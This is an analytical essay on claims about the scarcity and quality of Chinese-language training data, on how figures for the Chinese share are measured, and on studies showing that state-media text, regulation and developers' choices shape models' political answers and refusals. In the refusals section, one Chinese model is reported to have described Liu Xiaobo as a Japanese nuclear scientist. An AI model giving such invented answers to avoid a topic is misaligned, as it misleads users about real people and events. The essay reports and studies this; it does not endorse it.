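# Wu Hequan on the scarcity and quality of Chinese-language training data

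## Wu Hequan's argument about Chinese training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, most of it in English and only a small part in Chinese. A number of Chinese researchers argue that this imbalance weakens China's own models and exposes them to foreign values, and that China should build better collections of Chinese text. The section title attributes this argument to Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), a telecommunications engineer and one of the senior figures of the Chinese internet, but a short search found no dated statement by him on Chinese training data. He may well have made one. Until it is found, no figure or step of the argument can safely be attributed to him, so each is credited below to whoever put it in writing.

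Wu made his reputation in communication networks. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national body whose members advise the state on technology, elected him in 1999, and he is a former president of the Internet Society of China, an industry association. The biographical note in Wu and Han (2020), a page of dedications in a Chinese science journal, also lists a post as adviser to the telecoms group China Information Communication Technologies and a long career in digital and optical communication systems. None of this is work on language models, so on training data he would have the authority of a senior adviser, which counts for a good deal in Chinese technology policy, but not that of someone who has trained a model.

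His public statements from 2026 concern other topics. In August he gave a keynote in Beijing on internet resources for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Chen Haoxing's *邬贺铨：AI兴起 互联网基础资源技术创新正当时* (2026) reports that the talk dealt with domain names and with IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Wu complained that China, for historical reasons, has usually been in a passive position in obtaining such resources, and he wanted a fairer global distribution. Although this argument and the one about Chinese text both start from a shared resource to which China came late, the reasoning about addresses does not carry over to text, because any number of models can learn from the same page but two networks cannot use the same public address. In a March interview, excerpted in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence*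 (2026), he remarked that agents easily absorb false information, which is closer to the topic of data quality but does not concern language. Without a statement on training data from 2023 to 2025 to compare with a later one, we cannot tell whether his view of it changed.

### How a model learns from text

A model's training corpus is the text and other material it learns from. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model processes, which can be words, parts of words or Chinese characters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

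The quantity that pretraining tries to make small is the average of −log *p* over the whole corpus, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 4.6. Nobody hands the model a list of facts. It picks up that the Yangtze reaches the sea near Shanghai because this helps to predict sentences about the Yangtze. And since the penalty is an average over tokens, a language that supplies 5 per cent of the tokens supplies 5 per cent of the terms in the average. The worry about Chinese starts from this arithmetic. (A small share of a very large corpus can still be a great deal of text, which is one reason why percentages alone do not settle the matter.)

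A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and is not yet good at answering questions. Post-training shapes how it answers, using far less data than pretraining. People write good replies to sample requests or rate the model's own attempts, and further training moves the model towards the replies they prefer. ChatGPT owed much of its advance over earlier models to such human-labelled data. The same sequence works on a small scale. In *An Open-Source Large Language Model for Chinese Education Research*, Liu, Hao and Zhou (2025) pretrained a model of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and then fine-tuned it on instructions.

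A model gets its knowledge roughly from pretraining and its manner from post-training, but the pretraining corpus also contains attitudes, and post-training examples can also teach facts. Much of the dispute about values is over how much of a model's attitudes come from pretraining.

Data labelling means adding tags, answers or ratings to raw data so that a model can learn from them. The term has a narrow and a broad sense in Chinese policy, and CAICT's *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a study of the labelling industry by a state research institute and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, defines both. In the narrow sense, labelling is marking up raw data to turn human knowledge into information a machine can recognise. The broad sense also includes screening, cleaning, sorting, annotation and quality checks. A proposal to label more Chinese data therefore covers cleaning up web pages for pretraining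 only if it uses the broad definition.

### The argument step by step

The argument is that models reflect their training corpus, and Chinese is a small part of that corpus, so models learn less about China, handle Chinese less well, and absorb values from foreign text. The conclusion is that China must build its own data. None of these steps turned up in Wu's own words, so sorting them into those he states and those he only implies would be guesswork. Most of them come from other Chinese authors, and some are better supported than others.

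The weak claim that models reflect their corpus is hard to dispute, because pretraining consists of predicting that corpus. In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考*, a paper from the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Li Dong (2024) makes the much stronger claim that how well a model's training turns out depends directly on how comprehensive its corpus is, and that the political stance of its answers depends mainly on what the corpus contains. The claim about knowledge fits how pretraining works, but the claim about politics needs separate evidence because developers later use post-training to change how a model answers.

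Writers usually cite two percentages to show how small the Chinese share is. Wang Chuang and Zhi Jiaqi (2024), in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*, put Chinese at 1.3 per cent of the world's websites and 4.8 per cent of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In August 2026, The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* repeated the first figure as a share of web content. Neither percentage measures how much Chinese text a Chinese company trains its own model on. The company can use a far higher share of Chinese than the open web has, as long as the text exists and the company can get access to it.

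On that last point, Chinese writers do not all describe the same shortage. Wang and Zhi say there is too little data, that its quality is low, and that it comes from too few sources. Tongji SEM's *Chen Qiang* (2024), a summary of a newspaper article by a management professor in Shanghai, describes China as having vast amounts of data of uneven quality and consistency. The two descriptions are compatible if much of the material is unusable or out of reach. Some of it is out of reach. As The Next Web reported, the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outsiders, and publishers have begun to add bans on AI training. In this debate, "scarcity" often means a shortage of clean text that developers may lawfully use, which more writing in Chinese would not fix.

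The inference from a small share of Chinese text to weaker models is the part of the argument that most needs testing. It combines two claims, that models handle the Chinese language badly and that they have learned too little about China. A model can learn about China from English books on Chinese history without learning any Chinese, and it can learn Chinese from machine-translated English articles without learning about China. Wang and Zhi accept that translation can make up part of the missing text, but this helps far more with the language than with knowledge of China.

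Their evidence for a handicap is indirect. They cite a Stanford University count in which the United States released 109 foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2023 and China released 20, and they name the shortage of training data as one cause of the gap, alongside algorithms and chips. A count of releases cannot separate these causes or show how well any of the models read Chinese. Liu and colleagues complain more modestly that research on open models has concentrated on general-purpose English data, which makes work on Chinese education harder. This is a good reason to train a specialised model, but it does not show how much worse the general models perform as a result.

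Li Dong's paper also makes the claim about values. It lists risks to public opinion, cultural identity and ideology from what AI systems tell their users, and its stated aim is to win China the initiative in international opinion. These risks follow if the political content of a model's answers comes mainly from the corpus and the corpus is mostly foreign. By contrast, *面向大模型训练的数据集质量评估模型与方法研究* (2024), by Li Zhezhu and Li Hongjin of a Beijing data company, sorts training data into raw, normalised, pretraining, fine-tuning and value-alignment data, on the ground that each has its own role at a different stage. A separate category for value-alignment data, which is used to make a model's answers fit a chosen set of values, implies that developers can work on values directly after pretraining. Foreign text might still have effects that such data fails to remove, but that is a narrower claim than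 Li Dong's, and an experiment could test it.

Calls for China to build its own data cover several projects. Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang (2025), in *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, find Chinese corpora short in both quantity and quality and propose a national platform to run them. Li Dong wants a national strategy with better rules, a correct political direction for the content, open access for the public good, and corpora that also serve the rest of the world. The small share of Chinese in training data does not by itself show that any of these is needed, since a developer could also license closed archives, translate text, or put more effort into post-training.

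The proposals also leave unresolved a conflict between the two motives behind the conclusion. If the problem is that models are trained on too little Chinese, almost any decent Chinese text helps, including text from Taiwan, Singapore or a contentious web forum. A corpus with a correct political direction would have to exclude some of that text, so it would be smaller than one built only for performance.

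## How small the Chinese share is, and whether it holds models back

The percentages in this debate measure the Chinese share of different things: websites, web data, and the training text of one American model from 2020. The official figure for Chinese companies' training data is far higher than any of them.

### Where the percentages come from

The 1.3 per cent figure comes from W3Techs, which surveys websites, and is the share of sites that publish in Chinese. A shop's five-page site counts as much as an online encyclopedia, so the figure is a poor guide to how much Chinese text exists. The Next Web compares it with 49 per cent for English, 6 per cent for Spanish and 5 per cent for Japanese. Japan has less than a tenth of China's population, so Japanese people are unlikely to write four times as much as Chinese people do. A larger share of their writing probably ends up on websites.

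Wang and Zhi follow the W3Techs series back to 2013, when the Chinese share was 4.3 per cent, and connect the decline with the move of more than 900 million users to mobile apps. A survey of websites doesn't count what people post inside WeChat, so part of the decline is writing that moved from websites to apps. Wang and Zhi overstate the change when they call it a 70 per cent fall in the number of Chinese pages, because the share can fall that much even while the number grows, if pages in other languages grow faster. The English figures are another reason for caution, because they fall from 60.6 per cent in Wang and Zhi's series for 2024 to 49 per cent in August 2026. New websites alone can hardly explain a drop of almost 12 points in two years, and W3Techs may have changed its sample or its method.

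Wang and Zhi put the Chinese share of Common Crawl at 4.8 per cent. The consultancy Sinolytics, in *AI: How China's tech companies cope with poor data quality* (2024), puts it at 5.2 per cent, against 43.2 per cent for English. Both call it a share of the "data" without specifying pages, characters or bytes. The Common Crawl share is still more useful than W3Techs' share of websites, because developers train on Common Crawl. It is also nearly four times as large, which would make sense if Chinese sites had more pages than the average site, though Common Crawl and W3Techs also sample the web differently.

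The lowest figure, about 0.1 per cent, is for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI published statistics for every language in the model's training mix. *Beyond English* (2025) lists 194 million tokens of Chinese, or 0.099 per cent, and 181 billion of English, or 92.6 per cent. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021), however, gives the size of the whole corpus as about 197 billion words, not tokens. The difference matters because Chinese, unlike English, has no spaces between words, so a program that counts them needs another rule for where each word ends.

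Imagine a corpus of only two sentences with the same meaning, "The Yangtze flows into the East China Sea near Shanghai" and 长江在上海附近流入东海. How much of this corpus is Chinese depends on the unit:

| Unit | Chinese | English | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of text between spaces | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Characters, including spaces | 11 | 55 | 17% |
| Words, after software has split the Chinese | 6 | 10 | 38% |
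| Bytes of storage in the usual encoding, UTF-8 | 33 | 55 | 38% |

This problem arises in practice. GDELT Project's *A First Look At The Linguistic Geography*, an analysis of television transcripts, describes transcription software that sometimes put a space after every Chinese character and sometimes did not. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* avoids the crudest error by taking its word counts from FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus whose makers used separate word-splitting software for different languages. But FineWeb2 leaves out English, so EleutherAI compares these counts with an estimate of 11.5 trillion English words, which it gets by dividing 15 trillion tokens by 1.3.

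If OpenAI's program split text at spaces, GPT-3's corpus contained more than 194 million words of Chinese. Even ten times that number would be only about 1 per cent of the corpus, so GPT-3 learned from very little Chinese.

Developers have since become less open about the languages in their training data. *MEXA* (2024) names Meta's Llama 2 as an exception. Its data was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese, according to automatic language detection. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts the Chinese share for Google's PaLM 2 at 3.45 per cent, a rough estimate based on a guess that 30 per cent of the training text was not English.

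*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that Chinese made up 0.8 per cent of the text used to train the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 0.3 per cent for Llama 3. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, commonly build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the merges is evidence of what the sample contained. The models' pretraining corpora may have had a different mix.

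The way a developer selects documents also changes the Chinese share. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, chose 30 languages for its own training mixture. Chinese accounts for 11.8 per cent of the bytes in those languages in FineWeb2, but only 3.9 per cent in the mixture. The software drew documents one at a time, which favoured languages with long documents, and Russian rose from 32.9 to 54.2 per cent. Once English, mathematics and code were added, Chinese made up 1.3 per cent of the whole, which matches the website figure by coincidence.

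### How 60 per cent can be true alongside 1.3 per cent

In August 2025 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, told a press conference that Chinese data now makes up more than 60 per cent of the training data for most Chinese models, and up to 80 per cent for some. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) and GMT8 Press' *The proportion of Chinese data used for training AI models* (2025) both report the statement. Neither specifies the models, the unit of measurement or the stage of training, so the figures might cover post-training data as well as the pretraining corpus.

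A developer using only Common Crawl could reach a 60 per cent Chinese share by keeping all of the Chinese text and discarding about 97 per cent of the rest, but the result would be only 8 per cent as large as the original. The developer could also add Chinese text from other sources, such as licensed archives or a company's own platform, or train on the same Chinese text several times, which raises the share without adding new text.

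A larger corpus can therefore contain less Chinese than a smaller one. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens that is 1 per cent Chinese contains 150 billion Chinese tokens, while a corpus of 1 trillion tokens that is 60 per cent Chinese contains 600 billion, four times as many. But a model trained on the smaller corpus has only 400 billion tokens of everything else to learn from, against almost 15 trillion for the other model.

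For learning facts, the amount of Chinese text matters more than its share, since adding English text does not remove the passages that mention a Chinese county. A low share can still harm a small model, where the languages compete for a limited number of parameters.

Corpora have also grown well beyond 1 trillion tokens. The Chinese lab rednote-hilab reports pretraining on 11.2 trillion in its *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025). If 60 per cent of a corpus that size were Chinese, it would contain 6.7 trillion Chinese tokens. The largest dataset that Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) released with *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* has 420 billion tokens of filtered Chinese text, about a sixteenth of that. So if Liu's figure holds for the largest models, their developers must have large private collections, accept much rougher text, or train on the same text repeatedly.

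### What better Chinese text does for a model

The OpenCSG paper also reports the most direct test of the case for better Chinese data. A team from Tsinghua University and the company OpenCSG pooled several open Chinese corpora and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models rate a million samples for educational value, from 0 to 5. They then trained a smaller model on those ratings, used it to score the rest, and dropped everything below 3 along with near-duplicates. This left 89 million documents, or about 200 billion tokens.

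Yu and colleagues next trained two language models from scratch, each with 2 billion parameters and the same design. They trained one on the filtered text and the other on a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered pool. Each model trained for more than 50,000 steps, with 512 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of over 50 billion tokens each.

The tests were C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. On both, the model trained on filtered text scored clearly higher after a sharp rise at around 45,000 steps. The paper shows the scores only as curves. The C-Eval axis runs from 24 to 36 per cent, and guessing among four options would score 25, so even the better model was weak, as one would expect at this size.

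The experiment supports the claim that quality matters. It does not test whether a shortage of Chinese data holds models back, because both models received the same amount of Chinese and no third model was trained on a mix of Chinese and English. The late jump also weakens the evidence, since a run that stopped at 40,000 steps would have shown a much smaller advantage.

A related trial shows that adding the wrong kind of Chinese text helps little. The same team had a model write 15 million textbook chapters, stories and guides in Chinese, then trained another 2-billion-parameter model on them. After two passes, the new model had gained only slightly on the baseline. The team attributes this to the sameness of the synthetic text and its heavy formatting. Human evaluators nevertheless found the model's answers well structured and full of knowledge.

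The paper's most useful figure for the scarcity argument may be that only 17.5 per cent of the team's unfiltered Chinese text scored above 3. This is good evidence that usable text is much scarcer than text in general, at least in open Chinese corpora. But "usable" here means educational like a textbook. The top marks go to pages suited to teaching in schools and universities, so a forum thread in dialect or a village chronicle could easily fall below the cut. A filter that raises exam scores may also remove some of the material that distinguishes a Chinese corpus from a translated one.

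### The case that the shortage matters little

Contrary to the usual argument, Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, does not consider the shortage of Chinese text an important constraint on China's large models. It makes this point in a section heading of *大模型训练数据白皮书* (2024), a white paper on training data written with a research institute in Fujian. The section starts from the same figures as Wang and Zhi, 1.3 per cent for Chinese and 59.8 per cent for English, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

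The company gives two reasons. First, much of what a model needs to know is objective fact, which is the same in either language, so good machine translation can fill the gap. Second, developers can compensate through the order of training. Alibaba cites SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages that its research arm built on Llama 2. Training began with documents in English, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, then concentrated on scarcer languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The white paper gives no test scores for this model, so it is unclear how well the method works.

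Alibaba makes one exception, for text that carries Chinese values, which it considers scarce and impossible to replace by translation. Elsewhere in the document, while arguing for looser rules on what data developers may use, it concedes that an insufficient supply of training data has to some extent limited China's efforts to catch up, especially in foundation models. Alibaba has a reason to stress the shortage when it wants easier access to data, and to deny that its models suffer from one when it is selling them. I would therefore give the technical reasons more weight than the company's verdict.

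Those reasons depend on cross-language transfer, in which a model uses in one language something it learned in another. Training can lead a model to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, so that arithmetic learned from English pages helps with a question in Chinese. *MEXA* compares a model's internal states for English sentences and their translations, and treats close agreement as a sign that ability in English will carry over.

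GPT-3 was trained on about 35 million words of Catalan, less than a fifth of the count for Chinese. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* nevertheless found that the model was strong at writing Catalan, though weaker at answering questions about a text. Catalan is close to Spanish and French, of which GPT-3 had billions of words, so this result probably overstates how well such a model would transfer to Chinese. *Beyond English* reports more recent experiments on translating all or part of a prompt into English before the model processes it. How much this helps varies with the language's similarity to English, the quality of the translation and the amount of pretraining text in that language. English can therefore make up for missing text, but less well for some languages than for others.

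The performance of Chinese models is also evidence that the low share of Chinese on the web does not severely handicap Chinese developers. Yu and colleagues, who set out to relieve a shortage of Chinese data, cite Qwen2, GLM and DeepSeek as strong performers, mostly trained on private data. rednote-hilab's model, which uses only 14 billion of its 142 billion parameters for each token, matched Qwen2.5-72B, a leading open Chinese model of the previous year.

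The Next Web, by contrast, says that China's models still trail the best American ones and that the data shortage explains part of the gap. It also reports that Chinese developers pay more per useful token because their models "must work harder", but gives no figure or experiment to support either claim. Liu's agency argues the reverse, that a growing supply of Chinese data is driving rapid improvement. Neither argument separates the effect of data from that of chips, methods and spending, which changed over the same period. Analysts in Meredith Chen's *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (2026) call language data "more winnable" for China than the contest over chips, but list scarcity and quality among the remaining problems.

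Forecasts that good text is about to run out also deserve some scepticism, because the predicted date has moved much later. Alibaba's white paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that books, papers and other high-quality text might be exhausted before 2024. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, the group estimated that the world's public supply could last up to six more years, though the two estimates may not cover quite the same material.

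### General ability and knowledge of China

This disagreement is much smaller if we consider a model's abilities separately from its knowledge of China. Mathematics, programming and the ability to follow an argument are much the same in every language, and models learn them well from English text. I think Alibaba is largely right about these abilities.

Its translation argument is weaker for facts that nobody has written down in English, such as a provincial rule on housing funds or how local courts have applied it. Machine translation into Chinese cannot supply these facts because there is no English text to translate. For such facts, the amount of accessible Chinese text limits a model, whatever its general ability.

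History is similar in that the main events are in every large corpus, but most of the older sources have not been digitised. Wang and Zhi estimate that China has about 200,000 titles of ancient books, of which under 30 per cent have been digitised. Even a digitised book may exist only as page images, which a language model cannot use as text until software has recognised the characters. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University quoted by The Next Web, wants the authorities to digitise archives, manuscripts and regional dialects.

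The shortage is probably worst for dialects, and the usual percentages don't show it. EleutherAI combines 19 separately coded varieties, including Mandarin and Cantonese, into one total for Chinese, while the Chinese text in *TokEval* is coded only as Mandarin. A corpus could be 60 per cent Chinese and contain hardly any Cantonese. Speakers of most other varieties use them mainly in conversation and write in standard Chinese, so there is little text to collect, and a developer would need recordings and transcripts.

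Benchmarks also tend to blur the distinction. C-Eval covers both physics and Chinese law, so a single average cannot show whether a model fails because it reasons badly or because its training data lacked the relevant statute. A better experiment would train several models on the same number of tokens, vary only the proportion of Chinese, and report scores for mathematics, law, history and dialect separately. If Alibaba is right, the mathematics scores would barely change as the Chinese share fell, while the scores on local law and dialect would drop.

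## Whether Chinese text gives a model Chinese values

The case for more Chinese data rests partly on general ability and partly on the claim that foreign text carries foreign assumptions, which a model then passes on to its users. The strongest version of the second argument is Li Dong's, not Wu's. He writes that ChatGPT was trained on an overwhelmingly English corpus, so its picture of Chinese culture is likely to be partial. Users in China who talk to it in Chinese absorb the outlook of that corpus without noticing, and may come to doubt or even reject the worth of their own culture. At worst, he argues, ChatGPT becomes a tool of ideological war that spreads "universal values" and "historical nihilism", the party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

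Li Dong offers no experiment to support his claim, and only one concrete case. In 2023, police in Gansu province caught a man who had used ChatGPT to invent news stories, which he then spread online. Any fluent model could have written those stories, regardless of its training data.

Chen Qiang (2024) makes a gentler version of the argument in *Strengthening Corpus Development for the Healthy Growth of Artificial Intelligence*. He wants corpora to educate a model as well as inform it, and his example is a care robot that treats old people with family-like warmth. A few lines later he asks that Chinese corpora reflect "socialist culture with Chinese characteristics", which is an official ideology and a very different thing to want from a model than kindness to the old.

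"Values" has at least three meanings in this debate: cultural familiarity, such as knowing that guests at a Chinese funeral often give money in a white envelope; social norms, such as how much weight a model gives to duty towards parents when a user asks about taking a job in a distant city; and conformity with official political positions. The same text can help with one and hurt another. A Taiwanese newspaper is full of Chinese customs but often departs from Beijing's line, which a model could learn from an English translation of a party congress report without learning many customs. The experiments below mostly measure political conformity, so they leave the cultural part of Li Dong's argument largely untested.

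### What state media does to a model's answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched for Chinese state media in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long stretches of wording with these articles. That is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

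Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

To test the effect of such text, the team used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training data had included very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Each copy then went through ordinary post-training in English. The team asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining.

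After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets moved the answers in the same direction, but less. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on general web text still said China is an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

Li Dong is therefore right that the content of a corpus can change a model's politics, and it may not take much text. But the result depended on which Chinese text the model learned from, not just on the language. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect, because the articles came at the end of pretraining and the model had little other Chinese to dilute them. The same 6,400 articles spread through trillions of tokens would have less influence.

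Since outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all translated into one language. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3 per cent of cases. On questions that did not concern China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

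In a second round, a language model judged the answers, and the gap was wider for larger models. The judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, and in 68.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus.

The team ran these audits in 2023 and 2024, on models now several generations old. In a test of memorisation, those models were given the first ten words of a phrase typical of Chinese state media and completed it correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, has since repeated the test and found that current models complete the phrases correctly substantially more often.

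These results fit poorly with Li Dong's account of the Chinese user who talks to ChatGPT, because that user gets answers that lean further towards Beijing than an English speaker does. The answers may still fall well short of the official line, since the comparison is only with English. The pattern also appears outside China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government in countries where the press was less free.

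### Pretraining against post-training

One objection to inferring a model's values from its training corpus is that developers can correct the model's answers in post-training. If this works well, the share of Chinese text in the corpus has little effect on the finished model's values.

Models from different makers differ even when they answer in the same language. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a fresh conversation, each model then rated on a five-point scale how positively its description portrayed the person. This avoids the unstable results of asking a model for its opinions directly, but the rating also depends on the model's own judgement of tone.

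Both the language of the question and the developer's home region affected how favourable models were to political figures. To show the combined effect, the team compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. But Chinese models also differed from each other when answering in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning, and the two leaned in opposite directions on the United States and Europe versus China and Russia.

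The language of the question cannot explain a difference between two models that both answered in Chinese. Post-training or the selection of pretraining text could explain it, but developers disclose too little about either to tell which did. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) state in an earlier version of the study that they did not try to identify causes.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, come closer to separating language from maker. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each, and asked most of the models in both languages. In Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer far more often:

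| Model | Origin | Refusals, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five American models | United States | 0 to 2.8% |

All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the corpus matters. But the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. That larger gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness in the Chinese models cannot explain it.

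Pan and Xu suspect that regulation helps explain the Chinese models' refusals. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and, if they can influence public opinion, to pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models and was the only one tested in a version that predates the rules. But it also came from a university, which could explain the difference instead, and the study is observational.

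A refusal can come from post-training or from separate software that blocks a question before the model processes it. According to the regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of sensitive content. Pan and Xu therefore show that the developer's choices matter more than the language of the question, but they don't show which choices are responsible.

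Refusals are also a limited expression of values. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer may keep a company out of trouble with the censors, but it conveys nothing about Chinese culture or norms.

An experiment with news commentary suggests that a mostly English corpus does not stop a model from expressing other values. Hu Zhengrong and Yan Jiaqi (2024), two media scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 write 720 comments on 120 international news events, with different values specified in the prompts. By default, ERNIE was closer to the values that China officially promotes, but GPT-4 was better at adopting a set of values on request. GPT-4 had evidently learned enough about those values to write from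 that point of view, even though they were not its default.

The best evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect again comes from Waight and colleagues. Their Llama models kept the slant of the scripted news after ordinary post-training in English, and commercial models' answers still differ between languages despite far more extensive post-training. Neither result shows that post-training aimed at removing these effects would fail. Waight and colleagues expect that companies could remove the difference between languages by extensive fine-tuning or by translating users' questions internally, but they add that this would hide the influence of state media without removing it.

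The two bodies of evidence are consistent if pretraining sets a model's defaults and post-training changes those the developer chooses to change. American companies have had little reason to correct what their models say in Chinese about the National People's Congress, while Chinese companies have a legal duty to control such answers. If so, Li Dong overstates the influence of the corpus when he says that political stance depends mainly on it. For a Chinese company, the foreign share of its corpus may be one of the easier political problems to manage.

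Social norms could be harder to handle, because a developer can list the sensitive political topics but not every situation in which a user might want advice about parents, marriage or money. *CVC*, a collection of Chinese value rules for use in alignment, is an attempt to address these norms after pretraining. According to its abstract, current methods for evaluating and aligning values have a Western cultural bias. If so, a model could pass the existing tests and still give advice that many Chinese users would find odd.

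### The corpora built with values in mind

Chinese institutions are working on both stages. On 15 September 2026 the Cybersecurity Association of China released version 4.0 of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026) lists the national computer emergency centre, Baidu, the speech technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu among the partners. Users must register and verify their identity to obtain the data.

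The corpus is 120 gigabytes. If that is plain text at three bytes per character, it holds about 40 billion Chinese characters, well under 1 per cent of the 11.2 trillion tokens that rednote-hilab used for a single model. The announcement calls the data high-quality, trusted and strictly processed, but doesn't give the criteria for trusted data or list what the association removed.

The mainstream values corpus has a more explicit purpose. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, builds it from party newspapers and websites and from important party and state documents. According to People's Daily (2026), it contains 32 million basic texts, 5 million image-text pairs, and 320,000 question-answer pairs. Staff write the answers themselves, concentrate on topics where models do badly, and put each answer through three rounds of review and three of proofreading.

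The basic texts suit pretraining, and the questions and answers look like material for post-training. Tang Weihong, who heads the website's research institute, says more than ten leading models are already connected to the corpus and that it has been effective in correcting them. She does not say whether the developers train on it or have their models look things up in it, and gives no measurements.

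An alliance of companies and universities has formed around this corpus. In June 2026 the website launched a platform that supplies data and tools to other media organisations. People's Daily reported that the partners include China Telecom's cloud business, iFlytek, the academic database CNKI and Peking University. The same page describes a machine for government offices that uses the corpus to help draft official documents. Conformity is useful here because a civil servant drafting a notice wants the approved wording.

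A corpus made from party media leaves out most of what Chinese people write, including forum arguments, private letters, most fiction and anything in dialect. It is a good source for official positions but not for social norms. Li Dong's plan for a national corpus is broader, adding classical texts, yearbooks and local gazetteers to Xuexi Qiangguo and other party sources. But he calls the political standard a "hard constraint" on all its contents, and he wants editors to review the historical material so that it reflects the materialist view of history.

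Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed most accounts of protests and other collective action from the Chinese internet. A developer who collected every available Chinese page, without any political filter, would still have little text about these events.

### Protecting a culture or controlling speech

The people who build these corpora describe their work as protection. Tang presents the mainstream values corpus as a remedy for biased values and false information in AI systems. She says her organisation also helps countries of the global South build local corpora, to protect the diversity of civilisations. Buyl and colleagues, writing from outside China, give this view some support. They say that no model is ideologically neutral, and that their findings may lead governments to encourage home-grown models that reflect local views, especially where a language has little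 text.

Critics describe the same work as political control. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* calls an earlier government-approved dataset another example of China "trying to control generative AI". Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, accepts that the Basic Corpus helps with the shortage of Chinese text, but adds that its makers may filter out suspect material in the process, though he gives no example. Waight and colleagues worry most that a model will repeat a government's wording as if it were neutral information, to users who cannot see where it came from.

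The Decoder also compares the earlier dataset with the 410 billion tokens of web text prepared for GPT-3, and the dataset looks small beside them. Size matters for a model's general ability, but it may not matter for political influence, given the political effect that 6,400 articles had on Llama 2.

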